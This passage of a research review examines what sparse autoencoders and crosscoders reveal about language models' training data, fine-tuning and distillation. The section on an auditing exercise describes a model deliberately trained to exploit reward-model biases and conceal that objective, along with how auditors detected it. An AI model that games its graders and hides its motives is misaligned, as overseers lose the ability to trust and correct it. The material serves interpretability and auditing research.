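In Heap and colleagues' tests the model was random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept real models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the dictionary random instead. In one version they fixed the direction of every feature at a random value and let training adjust only when each feature activates. In another they fixed the encoder's vectors, which largely determine when a feature activates, and trained the directions. A third version let each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

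These handicapped dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The directions in the third version are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so training can determine 36% of its squared length. Still, the scores show that a catalog can pass the standard checks even if many of its directions aren't the ones the model uses. The number of entries in such a catalog is weak evidence of how the model organizes what it learned.

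Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features. The best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

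This agrees with the frequency threshold found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the numbers are worse. Each autoencoder had exactly as many features as there were concepts, but still failed to recover most of the rare concepts.

### The same model, another dictionary

For a feature catalog to serve as evidence about a model, a second catalog of the same model should look similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* tests this by training dictionaries on the same model and text with different random starting values. The researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both produced that pair, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

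The 30% figure mentioned earlier comes from dictionaries of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the 160-million-parameter Pythia shared 42% of their features, even though the researchers trained them on the Pile, which is also Pythia's training text. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. ReLU autoencoders, the type Anthropic used for Sonnet, were more stable than TopK ones.

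The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for the small Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a reader could not have identified them from their labels. They tended to be the features that activated least often.

Rare features are also the ones from which an outsider would learn the most about the training data. If a developer publishes only one dictionary, it might include a feature for Yoruba greetings that another run on the same model would have missed, or lack one that another run would have found.

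The number of features for each language could be more stable across dictionaries than the individual features are. Two dictionaries might each have 4% of their features for French, even if few of those features match one for one. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this idea. It found that the features that changed with the seed carried little information and lay in small regions of the activation space that reappeared from run to run. The stability of counts per language would need a separate test.

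Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that matched under the same strict rule for Gemma 2 2B.

| Tokens | BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to its level with 500 million. A developer could therefore stop early, report good reconstruction and publish a catalog whose entries would mostly change with more text. In one loosely matched pair, the small dictionary's feature represented medical words, particularly about cancer, while the large dictionary's feature represented mathematical expressions and code. A reader looking for signs of medical data in the training text would have found them in the first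 feature but not the second.

More text won't necessarily solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed random fraction of the text converges to the one trained on all of it as the total grows. The proof assumes that a single set of features fits best and that training finds it. The differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds suggest that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice.

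The choice of text also affects the dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues' Russian example and Peng and colleagues' comparison of five collections showed that changing the source can have large effects. Ghosh and colleagues found that selection within one source matters too. They picked activations that lay far apart instead of sampling at random, and the resulting features scored higher for interpretability in 79% of comparisons, although reconstruction suffered. A developer that wants a readable catalog of features therefore has a reason to select its data this way, but then how much something counts in training the dictionary no longer reflects how common it is.

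### What checkpoints show about languages

Some open models come with checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training. Dictionaries trained on a series of these checkpoints show how features form as a model trains on a known mixture of text.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied LLM-jp-3-1.8B, a Japanese and English model whose training mixture is documented. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 features at each of six checkpoints, using equal amounts of Japanese and English Wikipedia, which is a different mixture from the model's own.

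| Content | Share of the model's training text | Share of the dictionaries' training text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 50% |
| Japanese | 36% | 50% |
| Code | 7% | No separate source |
| Korean | 0.05% | No separate source |
| Chinese | 0.02% | No separate source |

A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text in its top examples was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Early in training, most features were mixed, but only because they responded to seemingly random fragments. By the middle of training, more features were specific to one language. Toward the end, the mixed share rose again, this time because of features that responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as one for passages that define a term.

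Heap and colleagues found that features of untrained models respond to single tokens, but Inaba and colleagues found mostly uninterpretable features after 100 training steps and single-token features later. The two groups used different models, dictionary sizes and ways of preparing the activations, and a model 100 steps into training differs from an untrained one. Still, the disagreement means a null model's results may not carry over from one setup to another.

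Inaba and colleagues didn't compare the share of English and Japanese features with each language's share of the training text. Their dictionaries would be a poor basis for that comparison because they were built from Wikipedia. The model's training text included 114 billion tokens of code, and the dictionaries would show hardly any sign of them.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders, which let them follow the same feature from one checkpoint to the next. Their multilingual model was a one-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, whose developers documented its mix of languages. For a set of grammar tests, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right word would change if they switched off feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. If $E_{i,c}$ is that change, the feature's relative importance at the checkpoint is

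$$R_{i,c} = \frac{|E_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{i,c'}|}$$

where the sum runs over the checkpoints in the crosscoder, here after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. A detector for main verbs that worked only in English had 78% of its importance at the first checkpoint. A feature for the idea of a boss, active in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, split its importance 36%, 36% and 28%.

Bayazit and colleagues then took the ten most important features for each language and counted how many the languages shared. The overlap was higher at the end of training than at the earlier checkpoints, mostly among languages in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic had more language-specific features, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation. The researchers point to the more complex agreement rules in these two languages, and also suggest that such rules may be under-represented in the training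 data.

Both studies show a shift from features specific to one language to features shared across languages, but neither ranks the languages by when the model learned them. They also show why it is hard to infer a language's share of the training text from the number of features specific to it. Even if BLOOM's mixture stayed the same throughout training, the number of French-only features would differ between 6 billion and 341 billion tokens. Hindi could have many features of its own because the developers used a lot of Hindi text, or because its grammar and script set it apart from the other languages.

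Bayazit and colleagues also sampled the crosscoder's training text to match the known shares of BLOOM's ten largest languages. The dictionary was therefore trained on text that already had the language proportions an outsider would be trying to infer.

### The missing validation

No published study appears to have used a dictionary's statistics to predict the share of each data source in a documented training mixture, such as Pythia's or OLMo's. Researchers have tested mixture estimates based on other evidence, such as generated text, against the known mixtures of open models.

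The closest work on internal representations is by Merullo and colleagues, who estimate term frequencies from linear maps for facts, without a dictionary. They suggest that the method could reveal whether a model had trained on a particular domain, such as Java code. So far it predicts how often single terms occur. For pairs of terms in OLMo-7B, 68% of its estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 67% for always guessing the average. Nobody has validated a way to turn such estimates into a language's share of the training data.

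There is evidence that the training mixture leaves a detectable trace. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. They trained some only on English and the others on equal parts English and one of eight other languages. They then used 3,000 frequent English words to rotate each pair of models into a common set of coordinates, and measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white.

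Two models trained on the same English differ a little because of their random starting values, so the quantity of interest is the excess over that. Write $m(A,B)$ for the disagreement between models $A$ and $B$, and $\bar m_{\text{seed}}$ for the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds:

$$\Delta m = m(\text{English}, \text{bilingual}) - \bar m_{\text{seed}}$$

The median excess across languages was positive whether the researchers matched the models on the amount of English or on total training, and whether the models were trained on the same English documents or different ones. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where researchers often train dictionaries. A second language therefore changes how a model represents English. However, Mukherjee and colleagues used no dictionaries, tested only equal mixtures and always compared against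 a matched English-only model, which an outsider studying a commercial model does not have.

Their design could be adapted to fill the gap. Researchers would train otherwise identical models in which a second language makes up, say, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training text. They would train several dictionaries for each model, varying the language mix of the dictionary's text independently of the model's. They would repeat the experiment with different seeds and with random-weight copies of the models.

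Let $n_a/n_b$ be the ratio of features for languages $a$ and $b$, $p_a/p_b$ the ratio of the languages in the model's training text, and $q_a/q_b$ their ratio in the dictionary's. The researchers could then fit

$$\log\frac{n_a}{n_b} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} + \gamma\,\log\frac{q_a}{q_b} + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\beta$ is zero, feature counts say nothing about the model's mixture. The Sonnet study could not support such a fit, because $p$ and $q$ were nearly the same.

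Even with $\beta$ above zero, the inferred text ratio could be far off. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, and that differences between seeds shift the logarithm of the feature ratio by 0.1. Dividing by $\beta$ turns that shift into an error of 0.5 in the logarithm of the text ratio. A language with a true share of 10% could then appear to have a share anywhere from 6% to 15%, which might still be useful. But a reader who assumed that the dictionary's text had equal amounts of both languages, when the ratio was 3 to 1, would misjudge the model's ratio by a factor of $3^{0.8/0.2} = 81$.

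The experiment looks feasible with modest compute. Inaba and colleagues needed about an hour on two A100 GPUs to train each dictionary, on a model several times as large as those in *Double Trouble*. Twenty models with five dictionary mixtures and three seeds each would require 300 dictionaries, or about 600 GPU-hours at that rate, plus the compute to train the models.

A harder problem is that the fitted values may not carry over to large models. Features that span languages become more common late in training, so models trained on 100 million tokens may have too few of them to give a realistic $\beta$. The researchers would need to fit the formula on the small models and then use it unchanged to predict the documented language shares of larger ones, such as LLM-jp or BLOOM. Its predictions would also need to be more accurate than simpler estimates, such as one based on how well the model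 predicts text in each language, which anyone with the weights can compute without a dictionary.

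## Traces of fine-tuning and synthetic data in comparisons of two models

A single model's dictionary reflects both the text used to train the model and the text used to train the dictionary, and the two influences are hard to separate. Comparing two models on the same text avoids part of this problem, because whatever comes from that text should appear in both models' activations, and much of it cancels when a researcher subtracts one set from the other.

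The comparison is cleanest between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, meaning one that a developer has trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For a passage $t$, let $h^{\text{base}}(t)$ and $h^{\text{ft}}(t)$ be the activations before and after fine-tuning. The difference

$$\delta(t) = h^{\text{ft}}(t) - h^{\text{base}}(t)$$

would be zero for every passage if the developer had done no fine-tuning. The choice of passages affects which differences a researcher sees, but it can't create a difference between identical models. The method requires the weights of both models, so outsiders can use it only on open ones.

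### Reading a fine-tuning topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this idea to 33 fine-tuned versions of seven open models. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had been trained on harmful advice or a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

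The researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens, then averaged the differences at each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{t}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(t) - h^{\text{base}}_j(t)\right)$$

Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one passage and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning has added to everything the model processes.

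They interpreted this shift in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model during a prompt that repeats each of a series of words, so that the model's next word tends to name whatever the shift represents. For one cake model, the top words included "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". Second, they added the shift to the activations at every token while the model answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model produced text about a baking method.

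To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second language model, which had the correct answer, graded GPT-5's description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad topic, and a 4 required specific details.

| What GPT-5 could use | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
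|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences therefore reveal much that is hard to learn by questioning the model. However, the grades measure whether GPT-5 identified what the model had learned, which is not always what its training text contained. The cat model was fine-tuned on numbers, but GPT-5 got full marks for a description that began by saying the model had been fine-tuned on content about cats and pets.

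Minder and colleagues think that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} - \frac{\bar\delta\cdot(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}})}{|\bar\delta|^2}\,\bar\delta$$

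All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning text less well. Two predicted ordinary web text better, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third predicted web text slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

The trace fades when the fine-tuning data are more varied. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with different amounts of web text. Adding one web passage for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. The models still learned the false facts, though less firmly in some cases, especially for Llama.

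Commercial developers usually fine-tune on many tasks at once, so their models are likely to resemble the mixed cases. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training. The strength of a trace also doesn't measure a share of the data, since it depends on how uniform the data are as well as how much there is. Estimating the proportions of a fine-tuning mixture requires other methods, including some that work directly on the weights.

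### How a crosscoder separates the differences

An average difference combines everything that fine-tuning changed into one vector. A crosscoder can split the change into features. It computes one set of feature activations $f_i$ from both models, $A$ and $B$, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. After training, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

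$$R_i = \frac{|d_i^B|}{|d_i^A| + |d_i^B|}$$

A value near 1/2 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to model $B$. At 0.8, the feature's direction is four times as long in $B$ as in $A$.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while a feature for a small change in one model reduces the total error very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a loss for failing to predict the difference $\Delta$ between the activations of the fine-tuned and base models:

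$$L_\Delta = \left|\Delta - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}})\right|^2$$

Here $N$ contains 80% of the features. The researchers reserved the other 20% for what the models share and left them out of the sum so that these features could not account for the difference.

For a model trained on false documents about abortion in Kansas, this method found a feature whose top tokens included "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". For the cat model, it found one feature that combined cats with numbers and another for numbers alone. These features are closer to the real training text than the word "cat" is. However, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when they had it, so some top-activating examples may be passages from that data. They report that leaving the data out did not qualitatively change their results.

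### Comparing models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models that do not share an architecture. They divided the dictionary in advance into a set $I_A$ for model $A$ only, a set $I_B$ for model $B$ only and a shared set $I_S$. If $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' activations at matching points in a text, the loss, summed over the training data, is

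$$L = \left|x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\right|^2 + \left|x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\right|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary training term with weight $\alpha$. A feature in $I_A$ can't help reconstruct model $B$, so training has no reason to turn it into a shared feature.

The researchers made two comparisons, each using 100 million pairs of activations drawn equally from web text and chat transcripts. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they first had to align the activations. They then searched the features exclusive to one model for potentially concerning ones and tested these by strengthening or weakening them while the model generated text.

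| Comparison | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | Alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, in Qwen | Propaganda-like answers |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | American exceptionalism, in Llama | Strong claims of American superiority |
| gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | ChatGPT identity, in gpt-oss | The model says that it is ChatGPT |
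| gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Copyright refusal, in gpt-oss | The model refuses even a sandwich recipe |
| gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, in the DeepSeek model | Propaganda-like answers |

When the researchers weakened the copyright feature, gpt-oss attempted requests it would normally decline. Its answers quickly became less coherent, and it invented most of the supposedly copyrighted text. The feature controls refusal, so its existence is not evidence that the model memorized protected works; extraction tests check for memorization directly.

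The number of exclusive features doesn't measure how much two training sets differ, because the researchers choose it before training the crosscoder. In the main experiments, they set the exclusive partitions at 5% of the dictionary. They say most features in these partitions did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. In tests on artificial data, the partitioned design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually also produced more false positives.

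Some findings recur more reliably than others. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five versions of the Llama and Qwen crosscoder, which differed in random seed or partition size. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four, and narrower features for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two or three.

Counts of unique features from a standard crosscoder, which doesn't fix their number in advance, also need caution. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many more unique features in a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, than in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. A difference in architecture may therefore look like a difference in what the two models learned.

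### From a feature to its source

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these features came from. The copyright feature is consistent with at least three origins. OpenAI may have deliberately trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for copyrighted material. The model may have learned to refuse from the outputs of another OpenAI model. Or its pretraining text may have included chatbot refusals that people had posted online. Deliberate training seems the most likely, but only because developers commonly train models to refuse certain requests.

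The same problem affects the features that look most informative about pretraining data. Qwen's feature for alignment with party narratives could come from a large amount of Chinese state media in its pretraining text, or from a small set of fine-tuning examples that taught the model approved answers. If it came from fine-tuning, it would be almost no evidence about the language and source mix of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Llama's American exceptionalism feature is just as ambiguous.

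The DeepSeek result is not an independent replication, although Jiralerspong and Bricken present it as a replication in a separate model of Chinese origin. DeepSeek built that model by training the base version of Qwen3 8B on reasoning written by its own larger model, R1. So the feature could come from Qwen's pretraining or from R1's output, and a comparison with gpt-oss can't show which.

Comparing the Qwen base model, the Qwen chat model and the DeepSeek model would narrow down the direction's source. If the direction already had the same effect in the base model, Qwen's later chat training could not be its only source. Kassem and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own models by applying the directions they had found to the base model. Finding the effect in the base model would still not identify the documents responsible, since developers also put synthetic text and instructions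 into pretraining.

A feature of this kind also adds little to what anyone could learn by using the model. Users can see Qwen refuse to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, or gpt-oss decline requests for copyrighted text, without training a crosscoder. The comparison can still suggest which behaviors to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about the copyright behavior.

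### Looking for another model's outputs

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher", a practice called distillation. If a student acquires features from its teacher, a comparison might reveal that distillation took place and which model was the teacher.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared three Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for self-correction, often marked by the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. Turning off reasoning features made the distilled models much less likely to produce words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but had little effect on the originals.

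Half of the crosscoder's 400 million training tokens were reasoning text generated by R1. Both models processed this text, so it can't explain the difference between them, but a crosscoder trained on general text alone might have missed these features. These features also don't show that R1 was the teacher. The same habits could have come from another reasoning model or from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers.

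Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tested whether the training method makes a difference. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same dataset, one to imitate a teacher's complete reasoning and the other by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers were correct. The copy trained by imitation had a substantial number of features with $R_i$ above 0.8, and the other had few. The pattern held for two Qwen models and one Llama model. Many exclusive features might therefore suggest that a developer trained a model on another model's reasoning.

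*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) weakens that inference. Yu, Ye and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student on solutions written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. When they compared the student before and after this training, every feature had an $R_i$ close to 1/2. The student did not acquire the teacher's own features either. Those features would have become shared if it had, but 24 features were strongly specific to the teacher before training and 25 were afterwards.

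Yu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The type of crosscoder may also contribute to the difference. Shi and colleagues, like Baek and Tegmark, penalized active features, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model. Yu and colleagues avoided that penalty. Nobody has shown how much each factor contributes, so a lack of exclusive features is not evidence that a developer did not use distillation.

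There may still be a trace in how often the student uses features that it already had. Yu and colleagues examined on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. They tested one student with three teachers. In each case, more than 98% of the student's frequently used features became active less than 20% more or less often. With one teacher, however, some of the largest changes closely matched the teacher's own habits:

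| Feature | Change in the student | Difference between the teacher and the original student |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 35% less often | 34% less often |
| "So" and "Therefore" | 35% less often | 36% less often |
| "Maybe" and "perhaps" | 42% more often | 52% more often |

This result comes closest to showing an identifiable trace of a teacher in a student's features, but the teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained further, which makes a close match easier to find. With another of the teachers, the student barely changed.

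A proper test of identification would check whether a student's feature use moves closer to its real teacher's than to other candidates'. Yu and colleagues had suitable students but report no such test. Their method can measure a teacher's feature use only when the teacher's activations have the same number of entries as the student's, which rules out the two larger teachers.

Methods designed to detect distillation don't need features. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a test based on membership inference, which relies on models' tendency to predict text from their training data unusually well. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a second test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. It generates artificial queries to probe the student and uses the resulting scores to decide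 whether a given teacher was the source.

### Trigger phrases in the Tulu 3 data

Features are more useful for tracing a behavior to its source when researchers can also read the training text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published its fine-tuning data. They ran 10,000 of its training examples, each a prompt and a response, through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a public dictionary of 65,536 features. They used the dictionary only to label the text, so this step did not involve Tulu 3 itself.

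They then looked for features in the prompts that tended to occur with particular features in the responses. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of examples that contain features $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share that contain both, the strength of the link is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\left(p_{ij} / (p_i\, p_j)\right)}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

The result is 0 if the features occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. To find surprising links, the researchers looked for pairs of features with high values but labels that had little in common.

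Features for math, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts were linked with a feature for hope in the responses. The cause was a set of math solutions containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers tested Tulu 3 on new prompts, it also used the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a fictional character. Some coding questions with the same structure triggered it too. Tulu 3's developers started from Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta's own chat version of that model never used the phrase.

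The phrase is a trace of synthetic data, because the developers had told the model that wrote the solutions to include it. But Jiang and colleagues found it in the data before confirming it in the model. Someone with access only to Tulu 3 could have noticed the phrase in its answers and suspected a template without using a dictionary.

The researchers also applied the method to 5,000 documents from the Pile. Two of the links they found pointed to Stack Exchange-style discussions and Wikipedia articles, both major sources of the Pile. A dictionary can thus help identify the sources of a text sample, but identifying them from a model trained on the text is much harder.

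### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise run by Anthropic, a dictionary helped people find secret training data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to hide its objective. The training data included synthetic documents about the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

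According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some interpretability tools enabled auditors to succeed by helping them trace the model's odd behavior to the training data responsible. The dictionary in the exercise had an unusual advantage because Anthropic had trained it on the synthetic documents, so its top-activating examples could include passages from them. An auditor who found such a passage would be reading the secret data directly instead of inferring it from the model's internal activity.

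Dictionaries trained on other text have been less helpful. Sheshadri and colleagues recreated the model by training Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then examined it with a public dictionary trained on ordinary chats with the unmodified model. Among the 20 most active features at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, they found one that was active when the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places. It was also active on the synthetic documents.

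In the unmodified model, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so nobody browsing its catalog entry would suspect that the documents existed. Sheshadri and colleagues could make the connection because they had the documents to run through the model. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without the documents.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise, but auditors had no access to the training data and the dictionaries were trained only on generic text. Auditors with these and other existing tools found the hidden motivation less than 3% of the time. With a new tool that turns activations into written descriptions, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The conditions also differed from the original exercise, so the low success rate does not measure exactly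 how much the synthetic documents helped.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The new tool's descriptions of the model's activations also helped Anthropic's researchers, who could search the training data as outsiders cannot, find the data that caused this.

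## What published catalogs and circuit studies of commercial models disclose

Anthropic's researchers could search Claude's training data to explain its odd language switches. Outsiders have only what developers publish, so they need to know where the text in a published catalog came from.

### The example texts in Claude's catalog

The catalog for Claude 3 Sonnet might appear to reveal two of the model's training sources: Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and film or television subtitles. Of the five passages Templeton and colleagues print for a feature about the physicist Richard Feynman, four look like Hacker News comments, with usernames run into the text, and one looks like subtitles. For Abraham Lincoln, four passages look like subtitles and one like a Hacker News headline. A passage for a feature about code errors contains "Ask HN", the label forum users put on questions,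 and another looks like a log from a programmers' chat channel.

In an appendix, the researchers explain that they collected the example texts from the Pile and Common Crawl, "two standard research datasets", and not from Anthropic's internal training data. The Pile contains Hacker News discussions, subtitles and chat logs, so these passages probably came from it and are not evidence of what Anthropic trained Claude on.

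Top-activating examples need not be typical of the collection they come from. Hacker News has a weight of about 0.6% in the Pile and subtitles about 1.6%, yet all ten example passages for Feynman and Lincoln appear to come from those two sources.

The researchers also left out books3, a collection of pirated books in the Pile, so readers can't infer from its absence in the examples whether Anthropic trained Claude on those books. Any developer can remove a sensitive source from its examples without changing the dictionary.

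The main text is less clear about where the examples came from. It gives their source as "our SAE dataset", which would normally mean the text used to train the dictionaries. If that text was just the Pile and Common Crawl, the paper discloses a good deal, because the text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and the Pile's composition is public.

It seems more likely that they trained the dictionaries on internal text and then ran public text through the model to collect examples. In the acknowledgments, they thank a colleague for help curating datasets for visualizing features, which suggests that they used separate text for that. They also counted frequencies using a stand-in for the dictionaries' training text, which suggests that the real text was not a public dataset. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) list the training text as proprietary in *Llama Scope*, but they are outsiders and may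 have been relying on the same paper.

### What Anthropic withheld and conceded

Templeton and colleagues say that Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and showed text split into tokens by a simplified tokenizer instead of the real one. Of the withheld details, the real tokenizer would have revealed the most about training data, because developers usually build tokenizers from samples of text.

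The other omissions mainly protect the model's design. He et al. also list the ratio of dictionary features to entries in the model's activations as proprietary for both Claude and GPT-4. Anyone who knew this ratio could calculate the model's width from the number of features. For example, one dictionary for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features and a ratio of 16, so the model's activations have 65,536 / 16 = 4,096 entries.

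The researchers described the dictionaries' training text in two ways. In one place they call it "very similar" to Sonnet's pretraining data, and in another they call it similar to "parts of" that data. The difference matters for inferring proportions, because a sample of the web pages in a mixture could closely resemble part of the mixture while revealing nothing about how much code or how many books the developer added.

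"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that the text used for its feature catalog contained no conversations in the format used to fine-tune Claude. The catalog is therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuning data. Some features respond strongly to that format, but their printed examples include a job interview, people talking to Amazon's Alexa, and a simple chatbot called Olivia.

### GPT-4, Gemma and Qwen

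OpenAI published features for GPT-4 about two weeks after the Sonnet paper. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. OpenAI released dictionaries for the older GPT-2 but only a viewer for GPT-4. Outsiders can read the viewer's examples but can't run their own text through the GPT-4 dictionary.

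OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), prints five passages for a feature about flaws and imperfection. They read like web pages and include a parent writing about a toddler, a programmer discussing software, and some religious writing. OpenAI doesn't give their source, and He and colleagues list the dictionary's training text as proprietary. Even if the passages came from GPT-4's training text, they would show only that OpenAI used web pages, which is already generally accepted.

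A topic's absence from the viewer is also weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary therefore misses much of what GPT-4 learned.

Google has been more specific about its dictionaries' training text. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 2,000 dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of open models. They trained nearly all of them on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. Inferring the composition of that text would reveal something about Gemma 1's data, which may differ from Gemma 2's.

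The next release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), removes the mismatch by training dictionaries for Gemma 3 on text from the same distribution as the model's own pretraining data. For some settings, it also includes dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so outsiders can check whether a feature recurs across seeds.

The feature dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 were trained further on conversations. The users' prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Gemma wrote the replies. A reader who found a feature for a type of prompt common among LMSYS users might conclude that Google had fine-tuned Gemma on that collection, but such prompts may have appeared only in the dictionary's training data.

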